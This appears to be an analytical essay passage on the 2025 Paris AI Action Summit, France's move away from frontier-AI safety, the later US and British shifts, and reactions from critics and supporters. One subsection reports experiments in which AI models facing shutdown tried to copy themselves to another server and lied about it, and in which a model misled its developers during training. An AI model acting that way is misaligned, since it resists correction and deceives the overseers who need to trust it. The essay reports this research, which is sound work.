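The most useful dated evidence is Pouget's article of 24 July 2024, in which he wrote that France had "deprioritized" the risks of frontier AI to promote openness and innovation, at least partly in opposition to the American and British focus on security. Two days later, in Axios' *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024), Bouverot asked for action, and by then the meeting had its new name, the AI Action Summit.

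| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The French AI Commission proposes a broad programme for the summit |
| Early May 2024 | France and China publish their joint declaration on AI |
| 21–22 May 2024 | The Seoul summit drops "safety" from its name and adds innovation and inclusion |
| July 2024 | France has renamed its summit and given severe risks less priority |
| September 2024 | Draghi criticises the AI Act; California's governor vetoes a safety bill |
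| November 2024 | Trump wins the American presidential election |
| January 2025 | Britain publishes its growth plan for AI; Trump revokes Joe Biden's order on AI safety; American companies announce Stargate; DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
| 6 February 2025 | EU member states have approved the Paris declaration |
| 11 February 2025 | Vance speaks; the United States and Britain decline to sign; the Commission lists the liability proposal for withdrawal |
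| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute |

Trump's election, DeepSeek's success and Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American AI infrastructure, all came too late to explain why France changed the summit's direction, but they could still have affected the summit's final form. The declaration was not settled until early February, so the drafters had time to react to the new administration, and the speakers had even longer.

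Such an effect is most likely to show up in the investment announcements. Pinsent Masons suggests that people might see the French and EU packages as Europe's answer to Stargate, which is plausible given that both came within three weeks of it. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* reports OpenAI executives as saying that government leaders in private meetings cared more about getting large data centres built than about safety. But OpenAI was one of the companies behind Stargate, so leaders had a reason to raise data centres with it, and those who met its executives may have been unusually keen on building them.

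Some signs of a wider turn predate the American election, beginning with the Seoul summit's broader agenda in May 2024. That September, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required makers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* says he blocked it as too sweeping. Critics suspect France of protecting companies on its own territory, and the veto resembles that, since California is home to much of the AI industry. The veto also came after France had made its choice. Since California's legislature had passed the bill, the episode shows a split among politicians more than a general loss of interest in safety.

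The French AI Commission's proposal predates all of these. France may have been influenced by a mood that was already spreading in 2024, but it was among the first governments to act on it, and it controlled the programme of the summit where the turn away from safety became most visible.

### Whether the turn lasted

The next summit offers a partial test, because French companies had much less reason to shape it. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Safe and trusted AI was one of its seven themes, much as trusted AI had been one of five in Paris, so the new host did not put severe risks back at the centre. This supports the view that many governments have their own reasons to want a broad agenda. Pouget had noted in 2024 that many countries worried most about missing the benefits of AI. But India had co-chaired the Paris summit, so its choice was not independent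 of what happened there.

The US and British governments moved the other way later that year. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a set of commitments with AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, so the title does not limit the accord to future systems. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The promises are voluntary, like those made in Seoul, but an administration whose vice president had mocked worries about safety less than two years earlier was now asking companies for outside checks.

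Britain had kept more of its safety work all along. The AI Security Institute now sits within the Cabinet Office and still studies the risks of advanced AI. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in an appeal that the UK Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, a risk close to the one that governments had named at Bletchley Park and left out in Paris. But the appeal did not revive the British AI bill. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

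These reversals make it hard to call the turn of early 2025 permanent. But they can't show that a different host would have won a stronger text in February 2025, because by late 2026 AI had advanced a great deal and governments had more reason to worry. Burnham also intends to bypass the summits that Britain began and seek the agreement through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027.

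## The case that France rightly broadened the agenda, and the critics' answer

The organisers were open about changing the summit's purpose and said the change was right. Some people with no stake in French industry agreed, at least in part.

### Why the organisers dropped "safety"

In July 2024 Anne Bouverot explained the summit's new name on a podcast from the Washington AI Network (2024), a forum for American officials and AI experts. She said that talk of safety tends to focus on risks and stops people from being "on the front foot", and that after two summits governments had to show they were "not just meeting to meet". She also said companies had made enough voluntary promises. The Paris summit would take stock of them and then move towards technical standards, and companies would publish how they measured up. Bouverot agreed with the host that nobody really checks a voluntary promise.

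She also wanted to reach beyond "the happy few". She said that people everywhere she travelled wanted to take part in AI, and she promised countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia help with computing power, data and practical training. She doubted that frontier models or red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, meant much to ordinary citizens, and she preferred to talk about detecting cancer and improving education.

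One of Bouverot's answers came close to the position Mistral had taken during the AI Act talks. A large computer outage had hit Microsoft customers that day, and the host asked whether such failures put more pressure on her. She replied that chatbots were not critical systems and that governments should look at "use cases", such as AI in aviation. She need not have taken this idea from Mistral, since the Act's first draft was already based on it.

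Shortly before the summit, she was asked why the agenda left out the possibility that AI could escape human control. She answered more bluntly, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She thought Bletchley had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment" after the release of ChatGPT. The global debate had since moved on, she said, and France had not caused the shift. She added that the organisers wanted to work from existing scientific consensus and could not solve everything.

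Bouverot was partly right that the debate had moved on. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, gave a speech in London about more immediate dangers. She asked whether it was not "existential" for an old man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. But only two months before Bouverot's podcast interview, governments in Seoul had agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk.

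France also did some work on safety itself. Neuillé (2025), in *From Safety To Action*, notes that France announced INESIA, its equivalent of an AI safety institute, on 3 February, and that its joint declaration with China in May 2024 covered existential risk. This makes it harder to argue that the French government didn't believe in AI safety, though it kept the subject away from the centre of its own summit.

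### Support from outside French industry

Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, attended the Bletchley summit and found its focus on existential risk "really problematic". Researchers like her had spent years studying algorithmic discrimination and disinformation, and they felt that speculation about the future was crowding out their work. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, agreed and added that warnings about extinction give policymakers little they can act on now. Her employer has French founders and its business depends on open models, so she is closer to the French agenda than Wachter is.

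Tasioulas and colleagues, the Oxford scholars who criticised the American and British refusals, welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats and preferred the declaration's attention to human rights, sustainability and especially work. They argued that a policy in favour of workers requires governments to stop using safety as the overarching heading for regulation. Yet they too called the summit a missed opportunity, because the leading democracies had failed to agree on how to regulate AI. They wanted different rules from those discussed at Bletchley, but not fewer, so their position differed from Macron's pitch to investors.

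Others had fewer reservations. *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, welcomed the chance to marginalise "the so-called existential risks of AI" for good. An article on the website of eTrade for all, a partnership that supports digital trade in developing countries, acknowledged that the summit's ambitions were deliberately lower but called the turn to jobs and public benefit "a leap forward". Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who gave the opening keynote, told Stanford HAI that governments should begin with "science, not science fiction", though she also wanted guardrails.

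Poorer countries' interest in the broader agenda appears to have been real, judging by what their governments joined. Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria became partners of the summit's new foundation for public-interest AI. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Members & Supporters* lists India, Kenya, Morocco and Chile among its government supporters, along with Britain, which had refused to sign the declaration. The poorer countries had something to gain from shared data and computing power, and much less from a discussion of models that only a few American and Chinese companies could build.

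But some of the people who cared most about access thought the Paris summit did too little to improve it. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, told Davies (*'Devoid of any meaning'*, 2025) that the summit had neglected inequality between countries. He wanted more discussion of access to computing and of fair terms of trade between large technology companies and smaller states, particularly in the Global South.

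### What the public-interest projects delivered

The largest project was the foundation, Current AI. Its launch release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), announced $400 million from the French government, Google, Salesforce and several American foundations, among others. The money was for open datasets, open-source tools and ways to audit AI systems. Arthur Mensch of Mistral signed an open letter in support, along with the heads of Hugging Face, Aleph Alpha and Kyutai. Macron said in the release that Current AI would help develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe". He evidently saw no conflict between the public interest and French industrial policy, and open tools could well serve both.

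Current AI was slow to spend. In July 2026 The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* put total commitments above $400 million, including €100 million from the French government. Current AI had made its first grants that June, about sixteen months after its launch. They totalled $3.2 million, less than 1 per cent of the commitments, and went to four organisations working in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. It had also helped the Indian government's language unit build a pocket-sized device that runs AI offline in 22 Indian languages, and ten organisations had assembled an open-source chatbot for it in seven weeks. Ayah Bdeir, its chief executive, rejects size as the measure of success, which is reasonable for a language project but awkward for a group that hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

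The Coalition for Sustainable AI promised less. It began with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). By 2026 it had about 220 members. The coalition's presentation for newcomers describes it as an informal network that is not a legal entity and asks for no money. Members have compiled a directory of projects, worked with standards bodies on measuring AI's environmental costs and helped launch a competition to shrink AI models so that they use less energy. This work is useful, but members have no obligation to use less electricity.

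ROOST, a non-profit that makes free online safety tools, has the clearest results. It started with $28.5 million in money and donated services, according to its account of its first 100 days. One of its tools, Osprey, originally developed by the chat company Discord, helps platforms investigate abuse as it happens. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* reports that it handles over 50 million events a day on services such as the social network Bluesky. Another tool, Coop, helps small platforms protect children.

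Rob Reich called ROOST the summit's "bright spot" because it combined openness with safety. But the safety ROOST works on concerns abusive material and behaviour online, and its tools would do nothing to stop a frontier model from helping someone make a biological weapon. The public-interest projects were worth having, but none of them replaced the work on severe risk that governments had started at Bletchley and Seoul.

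### Whether there was evidence of loss of control

Bouverot's remark that there was no evidence was already hard to defend when she made it. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, placed several leading models in a fictional scenario where they faced shutdown. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied when the researchers asked why. The same month, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research showed that a version of Anthropic's Claude strategically misled its developers during training.

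These were artificial tests, and the copying failed. Bouverot could fairly have said that no model had escaped in the real world, or that experts disagreed about how likely it was. Stuart Russell thought the experiments showed exactly what researchers had been warning about for ten years. Yoshua Bengio invoked the precautionary principle, under which governments act against a sufficiently grave danger before scientists agree about it, as they have with human cloning. This was a real disagreement with Bouverot, who wanted to go no further than the scientific consensus.

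Bengio had led the International AI Safety Report, so he had a personal reason to want it better received. But he said he fully embraced the organisers' concern for poorer countries, and objected instead to what they had left out.

Loss of control probably deserved a place on the agenda by Bouverot's own standard of scientific consensus. Anthropic pointed out after the summit that Bengio's report had highlighted the potential for general-purpose AI to contribute to loss of control. Experts disagreed widely about how likely it was, and the organisers could have said so without dismissing the danger.

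### The campaign against the declaration

Transformer's *Leaked*, from an AI policy newsletter, printed a leaked draft of the summit statement dated 30 January. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, complained that it contained nothing concrete on technical research or on government testing of AI systems. He also thought that signing it would not be in the Trump administration's interests, and that if the US declined, Britain should consider doing the same. The article itself expressed doubt that the administration would accept the draft's focus on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. If that focus did put the Americans off, the broader agenda lost France a signature that a narrower text might have won.

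Russell called the omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. The objections changed nothing of substance in the statement. The newsletter describes the final text as identical to the draft, which is very nearly true, although the final text reproduced on Digital Watch, a website about digital policy, opens with a note limiting the statement to civil uses of AI.

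The Future of Life Institute went further and urged countries not to sign, CSIS reports, because it found the declaration vague and unambitious. Its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, said the organisers almost seemed to be trying "to undo Bletchley". He also claimed that countries refused the text because it was weak, which fits Britain's official explanation but not the reported American objections. The institute had called in 2023 for a pause on the largest AI experiments, so it was unlikely to approve of a summit that celebrated faster development. But its complaint about vagueness doesn't depend on supporting a pause, and people who oppose one made the same complaint.

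### Amodei and the other laboratory leaders

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called the summit a missed opportunity. In a company statement, he predicted that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to deal with three subjects, which Paris had treated quite differently.

- **Democratic leadership:** Amodei wanted democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, partly through control of the chip supply. This is a geopolitical aim, closer to Vance's speech than to anything Bengio asked for, and France could hardly have adopted it while seeking China's signature.
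- **Security risks:** He named help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. He wanted governments to enforce openness about companies' safety plans and to make it easier for outsiders to test models. Paris had dropped this subject almost entirely.
- **Economic disruption:** He wanted governments to monitor what AI does to jobs and eventually to share out the gains. The summit had taken up this subject, so his complaint here was about urgency.

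Anthropic had a commercial interest in some of what Amodei requested. It competes with Mistral and had published a safety framework in September 2023, whereas Mistral had missed the Paris deadline for publishing one, so compulsory transparency would have been less of a burden for Anthropic. Reich went too far in thinking that DeepSeek's success had disproved the idea that calls for safety merely protect established companies, because DeepSeek did not have to meet the rules Amodei proposed. Better reasons to take Amodei's request seriously are that the rules would have bound Anthropic too and that academics with nothing to sell were asking for much the same.

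The heads of other laboratories were milder. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who then expected human-level AI in three to five years, said on the eve of the summit that economists, philosophers and social scientists should spend more time on what kind of world people want once such systems exist. Transformer found no such conversation at the summit. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written in January that his company knew how to build human-level AI, but by then he was playing down the dangers he had once stressed. Amodei was harsher in a podcast interview that Reece (2025) quotes on his blog. He predicted that some people at the summit would "look like fools" in retrospect.

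### Critics who disliked the corporate tone

Many civil society groups shared the campaigners' disappointment but would have rejected much of what Amodei wanted. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp run AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated decisions. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they welcomed Current AI and were glad that AI's environmental costs had reached international politics. But they declined to join the sustainability coalition, which they saw as "window-dressing" without enforceable duties. They thought Macron was copying the American belief in ever larger models, which use vast amounts of energy and enrich a handful of companies. They criticised the whole investment drive, including the foreign data centres, and barely mentioned Mistral.

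Kak and Myers West, who lead AI Now, an American research institute critical of the technology industry, attended the summit as delegates and came to a similar view in *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*. They believed the summit had been an attempt to put the public interest first, but feared that a false sense of urgency about an AI race would hand the benefits to industry. They wrote that governments and companies were setting the terms elsewhere, in closed conversations. They did not name the companies, so this is a general suspicion of lobbying and not specific evidence about Mistral.

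Human rights groups also criticised the summit. Access Now, a digital rights group, judged that it fell below standards the UN General Assembly had already agreed on, and that civil society still had only a limited, improvised role. The Ada Lovelace Institute found no means of holding companies accountable for harm, according to UKTN's *Paris AI Summit declaration not strong enough, says Ada Lovelace* (2025). In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, Reporters Without Borders praised the mention of information integrity but noted the lack of concrete measures. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies that so many countries can usually agree only on weak wording.

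These complaints damage the organisers' case more than the safety campaigners' complaints do, because France had justified giving severe risks less attention by pointing to harms that people already suffer. Several groups that work on those harms found the summit nearly as lacking in substance as Tegmark did.

### Whether severe risks had to get less room

Some trade-off was unavoidable. Sessions ran in parallel, so nobody could attend everything. CSIS thought inviting over 100 countries made consensus much harder. A government with no large AI company may see little reason to spend its few hours in Paris on thresholds for frontier models.

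But the two agendas could also have supported each other. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, suggested that countries receiving help with AI could promise to follow good safety practices in return. He also wanted more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments, and a way to check that signatories kept them. According to Knott's lecture slides on the event, *Paris AI Summit summary*, Tegmark argued at a conference that week that medicine and other useful work need only specialised "tool AI", so governments could pursue the benefits without building systems they don't know how to control. That is contentious, since many companies expect the greatest benefits from general systems, but it shows that even a strong opponent of the declaration did not object to better healthcare.

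Bouverot's own plan from July 2024 also had room for both safety and a broader agenda. She wanted to review the companies' promises, turn them into standards and publish most test results, withholding only those that concerned national security. If the organisers had done this, safety would have had a substantial place in a broad summit. But according to Campos and Touzet, they left even the review out of the official programme. A wish to include more countries doesn't explain that omission.

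The United Nations has since tried a broader approach. The Paris declaration supported plans for a UN scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and some European officials told CSIS that they would rather rely on such bodies than hold more summits. By April 2026 Bengio was co-chairing the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to UN News (2026), and its findings were due to go to a dialogue open to all 193 member states.
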